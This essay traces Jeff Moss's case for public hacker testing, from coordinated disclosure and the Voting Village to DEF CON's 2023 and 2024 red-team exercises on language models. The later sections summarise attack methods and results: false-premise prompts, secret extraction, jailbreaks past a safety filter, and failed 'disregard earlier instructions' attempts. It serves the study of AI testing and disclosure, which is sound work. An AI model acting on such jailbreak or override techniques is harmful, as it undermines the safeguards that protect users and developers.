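# Jeff Moss's case for opening AI systems to public hacker testing

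## 1993 to 2022: Moss on hackers, governments and disclosure

Jeff Moss is an American computer security specialist who founded DEF CON and Black Hat, two conferences held in Las Vegas each summer. He has long argued that independent hackers should be free to test the technology other people depend on, and that governments should hear from them when writing rules for it. Since 2023 this argument has extended to generative AI, particularly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, hold a conversation and write computer code. Moss has said little on the record about testing AI, so any account of his views relies heavily on his earlier dealings with router makers, voting-machine vendors and spy agencies.

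Moss calls hackers "tinkerers, testers, and critical thinkers" in his epilogue to DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON and the University of Chicago's report on the 2024 conference. The word does not mean "criminals" here. At a hacker conference, hackers present flaws they have found, compete against each other and take equipment apart. At DEF CON, they do much of the taking apart in villages, which are volunteer-run areas that each cover one technology.

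Red teaming means attacking a system, on its owner's behalf or with the owner's consent, to find its flaws. A hacker who finds a flaw without such an arrangement has to decide whom to tell. Under coordinated disclosure, the hacker tells the maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix the flaw. Adam Shostack, who wrote the Almanack's appendix on the subject, uses Moss as his example. If Moss published a flaw in Microsoft's Windows Server, every company running it would be at slightly greater risk, but if he told Microsoft first, Microsoft could release a patch. Coordinated disclosure works only if the maker acts. Shostack also describes a researcher who found a major insurer's website displaying full social security numbers, told the insurer and the state regulator, and was still waiting months later. Going public would have pressured the insurer but also drawn attackers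 to the site.

Some organisations invite outsiders to report flaws through a vulnerability disclosure program, a standing channel with rules. A bug bounty is a payment for a valid report.

### From a party to government posts

Moss opened the first DEF CON in July 1993. InfoconDB's *Introduction*, an entry in an archive of conference talks, dates his welcome to 10 July. Richemont's *Jeff Moss*, a biography from the luxury-goods group where he is a director, instead gives 1992 as the founding year. He told the security podcast Malicious Life in 2021 that the event began as a farewell party for a Canadian network of dial-up bulletin boards. The network's organiser vanished, and Moss went ahead alone. SummerCon, an older gathering, was invitation-only and had not invited him, so he let in anyone who could get to Las Vegas, and about a hundred people came.

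Moss created Black Hat in 1997. In an interview for eWeek's *Black Hat, DEF CON Founder Offers Insight Into Security Shows, Trends* (2015), he described it as a "professional venue". He sold Black Hat in 2005 and kept DEF CON.

Moss became a government adviser in 2009, by his account almost by accident. According to a profile from the news site The Messenger, which Muffett (2023) republished as *Meet Joe Biden's Favorite Hacker*, a White House staffer telephoned Moss, who assumed the administration wanted a speaking slot at Black Hat. The staffer instead asked whether he would occasionally comment on government reports. Two months later the paperwork for a security clearance arrived, and Moss learned that he had agreed to join the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He was the only one of its 16 members from cybersecurity,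 according to Route Fifty's *Cybersecurity gets a seat on new Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2009), and he said he was not interested in being "just a token". He described the seat as a chance for the security community to be heard in SC Magazine's *DHS appoints former hacker, Black Hat founder to council*.

According to Richemont, he stayed on that council until 2020. He left after failing what he called the Trump administration's "political vetting". While on the council, he also worked as chief security officer of ICANN, the organisation that manages the system behind website names (Associated Press, 2011), from April 2011 to the end of 2013 (ICANN, 2013). From 2021 to 2025 he sat on the advisory committee of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian networks, and from 2024 to 2025 he also advised the White House's national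 cyber director.

Richemont lists Moss as an inaugural member of Britain's Government Cyber Advisory Board from October 2022, the month the board started work according to *Calling all cyber security professionals* (Powell, 2024). A UK Government press release also names him as a member.

At CISA, Moss chaired a technical group that met about once a week, heard from experts on a topic the agency had chosen, and sent in recommendations. CISA then told the group which ones it would accept, change or reject. Moss valued CISA's explanations more than how often it accepted the group's advice. "We just need to know that our advice was taken seriously," he said in the profile Muffett republished, adding that there might be "totally valid reasons" not to follow it.

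### Officials at a hacker conference

Moss wanted officials at DEF CON from the first year. He told Malicious Life that the hacker underground of 1993 was full of rumour and he wanted people to hear from those who did the work, so he booked a well-known security engineer and a prosecutor who had pursued software pirates. He also faxed an invitation to the FBI because he thought agents would turn up anyway. An agent told him by telephone that the bureau could not send anyone to talk about policy, but at the end of the weekend a man lifted his shirt to show Moss an FBI badge. Moss says this early friendliness kept later relations playful. The conference ran a game called Spot the Fed, in which anyone who picked out a federal agent to the crowd's satisfaction won a T-shirt, as did the agent.

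Relations between hackers and the government were at their warmest in July 2012, when General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), spoke at the twentieth DEF CON. The NSA's notice, *General Alexander gives keynote at DEF CON® 20 Hacking Conference* (2012), stressed "shared responsibilities". SecurityWeek's *NSA Chief General Keith Alexander Addresses DEF CON Attendees* described the talk as sounding partly like a recruitment pitch and partly like a campaign speech for cybersecurity legislation. The NSA also ran a kiosk with job applications, according to The Washington Times (2013). Moss asked Alexander whether the agency kept files on millions of Americans, and Alexander denied it.

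In June 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden exposed the scale of the agency's surveillance. On 10 July, Moss posted a notice on DEF CON's website asking federal staff to take a "time-out" and stay away that year. In the notice, which forum member runnerup copied into *DC21 :: Time apart from Feds*, Moss described a community that ran on "openness, verified trust, and mutual respect". He told Reuters, in a story that Derechos reposted, that the decision had been "a tough call" and that some distance could be healthy while emotions ran high.

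The request was narrower than the headlines suggested, because officials already booked to speak were still invited, as Agence France-Presse reported in *US spies not wanted at infamous hacker meet* (2013). Alexander spoke at Black Hat three weeks later, and Moss gave him credit for coming when he could easily have backed out, in a radio report carried by WFAE (2013).

Moss was willing to have government officials back if they were candid and took hard questions. By 2015 he described the relationship as "trust, but verify", and told Chapman (2015), in *Uneasy detente between Def Con hackers, 'feds'*, that the spy agencies could come back and explain themselves but that nobody had had the guts. He welcomed a deputy secretary of DHS that year because the leaks had not implicated the department. By 2016 the programme included a "Meet the Feds" panel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's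 *At cybersecurity gatherings, a thaw between feds and hackers*, and congressional aides had begun to visit, at first mostly to be able to say they had been there. Moss and others then built a policy track to make these visits more substantive. In *National Cyber Director Coker Opening Remarks at DEF CON*, Coker (2024) reminded a former White House official that the man's employers had not allowed him to attend two decades earlier.

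Moss says officials who consult hackers get advice from people with nothing to sell. He argues that anyone who wants to find the best lock has to ask people who like taking locks apart. Hackers, in turn, get a hearing and learn why governments sometimes decline good advice. But he also worries that a hacker who joins the discussions will find it harder to complain from outside, and that one who advises badly can "poison the well" for the next.

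The evidence for Moss's claim to speak for users as well as hackers is thinner. He writes on his social media profile that he is working to get hackers and researchers "a seat at the Policy table". The phrase about hackers "representing users" in policy debates is Security Weekly's wording, from its summary of the April 2023 podcast *The Intersection of Hacking, Technology and Civil Society with Jeff Moss*. Nina Alli of the Biohacking Village made the point more directly on a Lawfare podcast, saying that the village's hackers are themselves users of the industries they test.

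Moss's reasoning, reconstructed here in an order he does not use, is that manufacturers have reasons to keep quiet about flaws, as do spies and criminals who exploit them. The flaws harm users, who cannot inspect the product. Independent hackers can inspect it and have less reason to stay silent, so a government that hears only from manufacturers will miss what users need it to know. The last step is weak because skill at finding flaws does not give anyone a mandate from users, and hackers have their own interests in reputation and in avoiding prosecution.

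### The Cisco dispute

In July 2005 Moss had to defend disclosure against a company and its lawyers. (Shostack's appendix to the Almanack misdates this to 2007.) Michael Lynn, a researcher at the security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS), planned to show at Black Hat how an attacker could take over Cisco's routers, the machines that direct most internet traffic. Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap* explained that the method used a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can sometimes get the machine to run it as instructions.

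Lynn's lawyer, Granick (2005), wrote in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* that Cisco had already fixed the flaw and stopped distributing the vulnerable code. Lynn complained that the company had done far too little to get customers to upgrade.

ISS had approved the talk, then forbade it shortly before the conference. Cisco threatened legal action to stop the organisers from letting Lynn speak. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005), Cisco workers tore 20 pages out of the printed programme and the company ordered 2,000 CDs destroyed. Black Hat at first appeared to go along. According to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages*, the audience was told that Lynn would not discuss the router flaw. Lynn then announced that he had just quit his job, and gave the talk.

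By that evening Cisco and ISS had sued both Lynn and Black Hat. They claimed copyright in the slides and in fragments of Cisco's code, and accused Lynn of taking trade secrets by reverse engineering, or working out from the finished product how it was built. Granick considered the trade-secret claim weak because California's statute treats reverse engineering by itself as a proper way to learn a secret. No judge ruled on the point. The parties settled within 24 hours. Lynn and Black Hat accepted a court order barring them from distributing the presentation, its video or the code, and the companies agreed to drop the suit once Lynn and Black Hat had complied. Two FBI agents also came to the conference to ask about the talk.

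Cisco said it did not object to the discovery itself. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), it objected that Lynn and Black Hat had not followed the industry's procedures for responsible disclosure, and that the conference had refused a safer version of the talk prepared by Cisco and ISS. As Granick understood it, Black Hat considered the slot Lynn's and would let him change his subject, but would not give his place to the company whose product he had planned to discuss. A Cisco spokesman also pointed out, in eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw*, that Lynn admitted deceiving the organisers. So Moss did not plan the defiance. His conference removed material under pressure, and he stood by Lynn afterwards.

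Moss told reporters that the talk showed people why they had to update their software. "It wasn't a roadmap to world destruction," he said in a story carried by TMCnet. That November, in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, Moss (2005) argued at greater length that Lynn had revealed no new vulnerability and had followed accepted disclosure procedures, and that customers had since patched thousands of routers that would otherwise have stayed exposed. He gave no source for that figure, and he was writing as a recent defendant. He also misdates the court order, placing it hours before the conference opened, while Granick's account and the date on Cisco's statement both place it after the talk.

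The two sides disagreed about how long a researcher must wait before disclosing a flaw. Cisco had a fix, but Moss and Lynn thought a fix protected nobody if customers had not installed it and did not know they urgently needed it.

Moss proposed three remedies. First, companies should encourage outside research and respond to it promptly. He named Microsoft as a good example and Oracle as a bad one. Second, companies should publish a disclosure process with named contacts and keep to it, since punishing researchers drives them underground or leads them to publish without warning. Third, courts and lawmakers should settle whether American copyright law allows reverse engineering for security purposes. The second proposal closely resembles a vulnerability disclosure program. By 2023, every US federal agency had to run one for its public websites. The third was meant to give researchers much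 the same protection as a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban those who test in good faith and within stated rules. Moss also said Black Hat would keep choosing speakers exactly as before.

### The Voting Village

DEF CON's closest precedent for public testing of AI began in the summer of 2017, when Moss and his colleagues bought used voting machines online and let anyone at the conference take them apart. Testers didn't need an employer or election office to vouch for them, and vendors didn't choose them. Manufacturers sent threatening letters, and Moss recalled in the profile Muffett republished that "everybody was terrified" of a lawsuit, but none came. Participants compromised every machine, some within hours.

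Matt Blaze and Catherine Terranova, writing for DEF CON Franklin about the Village's 2024 session, reported new vulnerabilities in several widely used voting machines, both those that mark a paper ballot for the voter and those that record votes electronically. One vendor voluntarily brought a proposed mobile voting system, and participants found critical flaws in it during the event. Blaze and Terranova concluded that officials should use systems in which a software fault cannot change a result unnoticed, such as paper ballots with audits that check a sample of them against the count.

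Election officials and vendors objected that the setting was unrealistic. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include most states' chief election officials, complained in August 2018 that the Village did not reproduce the networks and physical security of a real election. The vendor Election Systems & Software told customers that hackers would of course get inside machines they could handle freely, without poll workers, locks or seals to stop them. The organisers had already partly answered this objection in their report on the 2017 event, which stressed that participants with little knowledge of voting machines, and without proper documentation or tools, had still broken in quickly.

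That answer meets half of the objection. A foreign government could buy the same models and study them for years, so a serious attacker would have more time and preparation than the Village's testers had. But finding a flaw at a conference shows only that the flaw exists. Whether anyone could reach enough machines during an election without being noticed depends on seals, staff and procedures that the Village did not test. After the 2020 election, people who denied Donald Trump's defeat ignored this distinction and cited the Village's findings to support false claims of vote-tampering.

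Moss said the political uproar surprised him. He still believes the Voting Village advanced voting-machine security "by a decade or more", though he offers no measurement to support that estimate. When Malicious Life asked him in 2021 about DEF CON's future, he said that policymakers had finally begun to understand technology, and that the conference might help its other villages write reports as the Voting Village had. The first one he named was the AI Village. In 2023, its volunteers ran the first Generative Red Team, a public test of language models.

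## 2023: the argument applied to AI, and the first public test

Moss opened Black Hat on 9 August 2023, two days before the Generative Red Team began at DEF CON. He said he was "completely burned out on the topic" of AI and was covering it only because it was not going away (Brumfield, 2023, *Postcards from Hacker Summer Camp 2023*).

His main point was that AI is "essentially prediction" and that predictions keep getting cheaper. He said companies would benefit soonest where they could restate a problem as a prediction. Dark Reading's *Black Hat Opens With Call to Steer AI From Predictions to Policy* (2023) reported his example of log analysis, in which security staff search records of computer activity for signs of a break-in. A model could instead predict which entries matter. He compared this to smart cars, which use human drivers' past behavior to predict when to brake. Press accounts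 of the talk do not mention him asking how to tell whether the predictions were right, the question testers at DEF CON were about to examine.

Moss was more critical about training data. Zoom had just changed its terms of service to let it train AI on some customer data. "I'm not cool with that," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report from Black Hat* (2023), and he complained that users had no opt-out button. He also asked whether a company has the right to copy the internet in bulk to train a system it sells. He expected authentic information to become harder to find, and wondered whether people would pay extra for a painting or music made by a human.

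Moss was hopeful about regulation. "We've never really seen governments get ahead of things," he said in Channel Futures' *Black Hat USA*, and he concluded that security people had a chance to help write the rules for AI. He suggested they discuss who should be responsible for an algorithm and what data companies may train on. He also raised his worry about hackers giving bad advice, and called this a "dangerous period".

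Davi Ottenheimer called Moss's history "entirely false" in a 2023 flyingpenguin blog post, *Deception From a BlackHat Conference Keynote About Regulating AI*. He gave three counterexamples: the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission; the Defense Department's funding of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969; and the Telecommunications Act of 1996. He also argued that regulation is inherently forward-looking, giving the example of car-safety rules that pushed manufacturers to develop airbags.

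Most of these examples do not show a government writing rules before a technology spread. By 1934, Americans had been making telephone calls for half a century and listening to commercial radio for more than a decade. The government's support for ARPANET was research funding rather than regulation, and safety rules for cars came long after cars did. The 1996 Act is a better example because Congress passed it before most Americans were online, and it included the provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Moss overstated his case, but he was right that lawmakers usually act after a technology has spread.

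Governments were also not as far ahead on AI as Moss implied. In August 2023 the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was a set of principles without legal force, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and ChatGPT had been public for nine months. But his practical advice doesn't depend on the history, because outsiders have the most influence while officials are still drafting rules, as they were in 2023.

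### Moss's argument, step by step

Moss appears to have published nothing about the Generative Red Team itself. He may have discussed it in his on-stage talk with Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, on 11 August. InfoconDB's *Secretary of the Department of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas* (2023) lists the 45-minute session without a transcript. Mayorkas announced there that his department would extend its bug bounty, Hack DHS, to AI. *DHS chief Mayorkas helps open Def Con* (Mitchell, 2023) quotes him telling the hackers, "You see things we do not see." Losey (2023), who attended, writes in *DefCon Chronicles* that Moss repeated the White House's invitation to hackers "in a low key way".

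His closest comment came that December, in the profile that Muffett republished. Moss said the idea of the White House announcing a contest at DEF CON would have made no sense to him ten years earlier. He probably meant the AI Cyber Challenge, a government competition to build AI that finds and fixes software bugs. The profile had just mentioned it alongside the public test.

Any argument from Moss for public testing of AI is therefore a reconstruction. It can draw on his epilogue to *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* (2025), his fullest recent statement, and on his remarks from 2023:

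1. Hackers find behaviour that makers did not expect. Moss writes in the epilogue that pushing technology "to behave in ways not imagined by its creators" is classic hacker thinking.
2. They check what makers claim. In the profile he calls this "a sanity check", and imagines asking a locksmith why a supposedly perfect lock opens with a ballpoint pen.
3. Findings should be open. In the epilogue he praises hackers who share discoveries publicly, and objects to growing attempts to keep knowledge out of the public domain.
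4. Technical experts cannot solve many of the most pressing security problems alone, because these involve social and regulatory interests. A broad audience has to understand them first, he writes in the epilogue.
5. Officials are still writing the rules for AI, so hackers can take part. He said this at Black Hat.
6. Independent hackers should therefore test AI models, publish what they find and help write the rules.

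Moss said or wrote each of the first five, but not together. The conclusion is a reconstruction. Applying anything he wrote in the epilogue to AI is also a reconstruction, because he wrote there about cybersecurity and the internet and never mentioned AI.

Openness is the hardest of these ideas to apply to AI. In his appendix for DEF CON Franklin, Shostack doubts that coordinated disclosure works the same way for AI, since for many uses, publishing a flaw inconveniences only the organisation running the system. That would strengthen Moss's case for publishing. But some ways of misusing a model work on many companies' models, and an attacker who learned one could use it to harm people who have never used those models.

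The point about experts shows that the public needs to understand the findings, but not that the public should do the testing. The organisers made the case for public testing. In the AI Village (2023) announcement, Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded the AI Village, argued that companies had mostly tested their models in private, and that the problems would persist "until more people know how to red team and assess them".

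### Getting the companies to take part

Cattell had the idea at DEF CON in August 2022, when he let visitors try two image generators at a demonstration table. They looked for racial and gender bias, and one visitor's harmless request produced a sexual image. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell says the biggest risk with generative AI is that a model "might just do something harmful with innocuous inputs". He later dropped images from the plan because they can upset people more than text.

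DEF CON's organisers hesitated because the test would ask people to make models produce hateful or harmful material on site, which broke the conference's code of conduct. They told Cattell to find willing companies first. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began publishing its failures without warning the company, and the few interested developers backed out. Cattell writes that the developers' security staff understood the plan but their lawyers and communications staff did not. By the end of January 2023, he and his colleagues had decided to cancel the test.

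Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, revived it. He arranged a trial with about 30 community college students at the South by Southwest festival in March, where Cattell met a member of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office liked the idea and backed it. Rumman Chowdhury, who later founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges. The White House announced the test on 4 May. Alan Mislove, an official at the office, said it gave the organisers technical help in the following months.

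The companies required the organisers to hide which company had made each model and to wait six months after DEF CON before disclosing findings. The public could therefore learn how language models fail in general, but not which company's models failed most. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft took part without supplying a model. The companies also helped choose what to test for. Chowdhury said in the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), that her group had designed the challenges "in equal partnership with the LLM companies", the White House and civil society groups. The Voting Village, by contrast, had not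 needed vendors' agreement.

### What the testers did

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops in 50-minute sessions. They included 220 students from 18 states whom SeedAI had flown in. Testers worked through a list of 21 challenges, each aimed at getting a model to produce one kind of failure, such as bad arithmetic, a made-up place, a false claim about American law, a stereotype, instructions for spying on someone, or a secret it was supposed to keep.

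Harder challenges earned more points. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) listed 20 points for getting a chatbot to make a false claim about a historical event and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. Testers submitted for grading any conversation they thought had succeeded. Independent judges reviewed the accepted submissions and awarded the points.

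Judging was difficult because the challenges left room for interpretation. A voting machine has plainly failed if a stranger can change the count, but judges had to decide what a model should have said before they could call its answer a failure. One challenge asked testers to get a model to call some people less valuable than others. A tester got a model to rate doctors above other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether that counted. Some thought the model was describing the profession's usefulness to society. Chowdhury thought it was ranking people, since who gets to become a doctor is not random. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell had been unable to grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

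Hacking experience helped less than one might expect. Testers manipulated the models with ordinary language, which one tester compared to a con rather than a hack. A researcher who had competed in hacking contests for 20 years told CyberScoop he was often stumped. A cybersecurity student with no experience using AI briefly led the scoreboard. The eventual winner, Cody Ho, studied AI at Stanford.

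Early on the Friday, the testing platform lost registrations on the crowded conference network. A quick fix put users' email addresses and passwords into URLs, which the system then logged. Scale AI, which ran the platform, told the organisers it had deleted the logged details.

The Generative Red Team paid no bounties, though its three winners each received a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Some hackers objected to working for nothing. Losey heard complaints of exploitation and pointed out that Hack DHS had paid only about $125,600 in its first year, or a little over $1,000 per flaw.

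### What they found

The organisers published their main report in the spring of 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary, which counts more than 17,000 conversations. The organisers' earlier slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give 17,469, from which testers submitted 6,384 for grading and had 2,702 accepted. That is 42% of submissions and about 15% of conversations. (The slides put the acceptance rate at 45%, which does not match their own counts.)

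ITPro Today carried success rates from the final report for several kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| Revealing a hidden card number or granting administrator access | More than half |
| False statements about law | 45% |
| Treating a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable | 24% |
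| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

These rates are useful for comparing kinds of failure. The models often got facts wrong, but they were harder to push into openly endorsing abuse. The rates do not measure how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because testers were trying to cause failures and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. Developers also supplied very different systems, from research models with little safety training to models surrounded by extra filters, and the data did not label which was which.

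The simplest method, putting a false claim into a question, was also the most reliable. Models often accepted the claim and added further falsehoods. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about models confirming users' false beliefs. More reassuringly, the report found that models given aggressive messages usually matched the user's tone, and occasionally calmed things down, but did not push users further towards extremes.

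The most common failures took no hacking skill, and an ordinary user could cause them by accident. This weakens the case for turning to hackers in particular and better supports opening the tests to everyone, as the organisers had done.

The test also gave hackers less room to find unexpected failures than Moss's argument calls for. Most challenges named a failure the organisers and companies had already thought of, although in one, hackers could elicit any harmful response by a method that wasn't on a handout of known tricks. Cattell contrasts this format with DEF CON's medical device lab, where hackers get the equipment and look for whatever they can find. Mislove wrote within weeks that the event had shown public red teaming could identify "novel AI risks", but by his own account the organisers were still analysing the results. The published findings mostly show how easily testers could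 produce known failures.

Staff of Google and Cohere, whose models were among those tested, helped write the final report, and the companies saw it before publication. The summary describes the analysis as independent.

The delay in publishing the findings was a further weakness. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune during the event, said they would not be public until about February 2024, and they came out even later. It also reported that fixing the flaws would take time and millions of dollars. Programmers can often correct a fault in conventional software by rewriting the instructions that cause it, but a language model's behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text, so no single line of code produces a false answer. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, said nobody could patch these systems "into submission" after building them. Bruce Schneier, a security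 technologist at Harvard, compared the state of AI to computer security 30 years earlier: "We're just breaking stuff left and right."

### How much do more testers help?

Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company cannot "red team at scale" internally. A larger group of testers is more likely to find a rare flaw. Suppose each tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw in a model. The probability that 100 testers all miss it is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so they have a 9.5% chance of finding it. With 2,200 testers, the chance rises to 89%.

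Now suppose the chance is 1 in 10 million. The same 2,200 testers would have only about a 0.02% chance of finding the flaw, and it would take roughly 7 million testers to have an even chance. Yet if the public then held a billion conversations with the model, each carrying the same risk, the flaw would appear about 100 times. A conference crowd can find flaws that a small team would probably miss, but it will almost certainly miss very rare ones that still affect people once a model is widely used.

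These figures assume that testers are independent, meaning that one person's failure to find the flaw doesn't change the next person's chances. But real testers read the same advice and try the same tricks. If all 2,200 did the same thing and got the same result, they would find no more than one tester would, so it matters who takes part as well as how many. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student whose first language is German, put the same questions to the models in English and German and found that they were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German, which testers who spoke only English would not have noticed.

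## 2024 and early 2025: the second test and the case against public red teaming

At the first Generative Red Team, testers could score points by getting a single bad answer from a model. Sven Cattell and the other organisers came to think that one bad answer proved too little. A language model's output is partly random, so its answers to the same question can vary in quality, and a developer can dismiss any single failure as a fluke. For the second test, at DEF CON in August 2024, AI Village asked hackers to write reports showing that a model failed more often than its makers said it would.

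They tested one model, OLMo, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops and releases openly. A companion model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. Testers received a model card, the developer's account of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A "flaw" meant unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits stated in the card, following the framework Cattell and two co-authors had proposed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Bias against an ethnic group, for example, could count as a flaw even if no attacker could exploit it.

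Staff from Ai2 and its partner, the Digital Safety Research Institute, acted as the company receiving the reports. They accepted or rejected each one, and testers who disagreed could take the dispute to independent experts.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who took part, works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he quotes one of the card's claims, that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer in 20 such questions is weak evidence against that claim, because a model that refuses exactly 95% will give at least one bad answer in 20 questions 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Ten bad answers in 100 would be better evidence, since such a model would give that many or more only about 3% of the time.

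Even that can mislead if a tester asks 100 questions about each of 20 groups and reports only the worst result. A model that refuses 95% of questions about every group would have about a 44% chance of failing to refuse ten or more questions about at least one of them. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a 90% refusal rate for questions about left-handed people should be enough to change a card. A developer can also cheat by choosing easy questions for the original 95% figure. AI Village expected such problems and invited people to attack the reporting process as well as the model.

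### Reports, bounties and a changed model card

Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties, according to DEF CON Franklin. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by organisers and members of the panel, counts 495 participants and 200 reports but puts the payout at $7,400.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Testers had mainly tried to get past WildGuard, and many submitted a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) when the panel wanted evidence of a pattern. After half a day, the panel raised the bounty for a proven flaw tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 payment for a single working jailbreak, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. Testers could then mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end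 of the day.

These rules frustrated one security engineer, who relied on jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel he learned to demonstrate patterns, and he left with $2,350, about 30% of all the money paid. He was probably the top earner who, as Franklin reports, had never heard of model evaluations before the event. (An evaluation is a fixed set of tests that measures how often a model does something wanted or unwanted.)

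Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report. He noticed that the card did not say whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, so he posed as a lawyer and asked it to summarise a nonexistent Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" that might affect food trucks. OLMo summarised the bill and gave it a number. He submitted eight such prompts, then wrote 12 more when the panel asked for 20. The panel then added a warning to the card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional.

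As evidence that the harm is real, McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers containing cases that a chatbot had invented. But they admit that Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which nobody had given the testers. Shea-Blymyer had found a gap in the documentation more than a danger Ai2 did not know about.

Some of the jailbreaks also reflected the event's setup more than Ai2's models. While reading reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo too leniently. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, OLMo received an instruction to refuse, which it did not always follow. A stricter setup would have inserted a refusal directly. Election officials had complained that the Voting Village tested machines outside their normal surroundings, and the same complaint applies here.

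On the second day, the panel required reports in English because its members had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. This requirement excluded discoveries like the one Andreas Haupt made in German in 2023.

### The Almanack's AI chapter

DEF CON Franklin published its Almanack in early February 2025 (Axios, *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says*, 2025). The AI chapter is headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Cattell's own contribution has a milder title, about the need to "integrate and unify for security", and never uses the word "bullshit". Moss's epilogue doesn't mention AI, so the heading is not evidence of his opinion.

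Cattell first argues that public red teaming of an AI model "is not possible" because developers' descriptions of what their models should do are fragmented. Writing a graphic murder scene, for example, would be a failure in a homework helper for children but ordinary work for a novelist's assistant. Unless the developer has said which product it is making, a tester can show what the model did but not that the model failed. The judges in 2023 had this problem when they argued over whether ranking doctors above other workers insulted anyone.

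Cattell's point goes too far for some harms. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, distinguish risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, from risks that everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as revealing private information. People can recognise the second kind without a model card. But of the 104 research papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second, so the point applies to most of what researchers have been testing for.

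Cattell next distinguishes evaluations, which test for problems somebody has already thought of, from traditional red teaming, which is meant to find unforeseen ones. Governments ask developers to "red team" their models, but he says that in practice this means running evaluations and reporting the scores. He argues that even the largest companies cannot afford test sets that cover every use of a language model, and that a small team at Microsoft or a government agency will always miss something.

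Makers of conventional software handle unexpected problems through vulnerability disclosure programs and bug bounties, and Cattell wants the same for AI. Developers would state a model's permitted uses and restrictions in a better model card. Outsiders would report behaviour that violates the card, with supporting statistics, and could report faults in the developer's evaluations. Accepted reports would improve the tests. He expects this to make each break "expensive and short lived", but not to make models unbreakable.

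Cattell rejects one-off red teaming but not outside hackers. "Hackers, paid with bounties, can do an amazing job at this," he writes. He says participants in the second test wrote better evaluations on security topics than those already available, though he gives no measurements.

The Almanack proposes a somewhat different remedy. It says that "a collection of great hacks" has not made AI systems secure, and that developers should design safer models from the start. It compares this with a US government research programme to translate old software into a programming language that rules out whole classes of bug, but leaves open what the equivalent would be for AI. Until there is one, developers will need people to keep finding faults, so Cattell's proposal is the more practical of the two.

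The editors also want developers to improve the underlying models, and suspect that companies prefer to discuss complete products to protect trade secrets. Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 AI products, argues for attacking the complete product in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), while acknowledging "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether such work is effective. The second Generative Red Team supports Microsoft's argument, because OLMo's safety depended partly on how the organisers had connected it to WildGuard, and nobody could have learned that by testing OLMo alone.

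### What remains of Moss's case

Cattell keeps much of the argument reconstructed from Moss's remarks. Hackers still look for behaviour that makers did not expect, and they check makers' claims. Cattell's disclosure programs also resemble the process Moss asked companies to publish after the Cisco dispute.

But the Voting Village's method is harder to apply to language models. Hackers there needed only the machines, because everyone knows that a voting machine should record votes accurately. To test a language model in Cattell's way, they also need the developer to say what it is for and to respond to their reports. This gives the developer a lot of control. A vague model card leaves testers with little to disprove, and one that disclaims most uses lets the developer dismiss most failures. For the second test, the organisers deliberately gave OLMo a card with claims the model could not meet,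 which a company's lawyers would be unlikely to approve.

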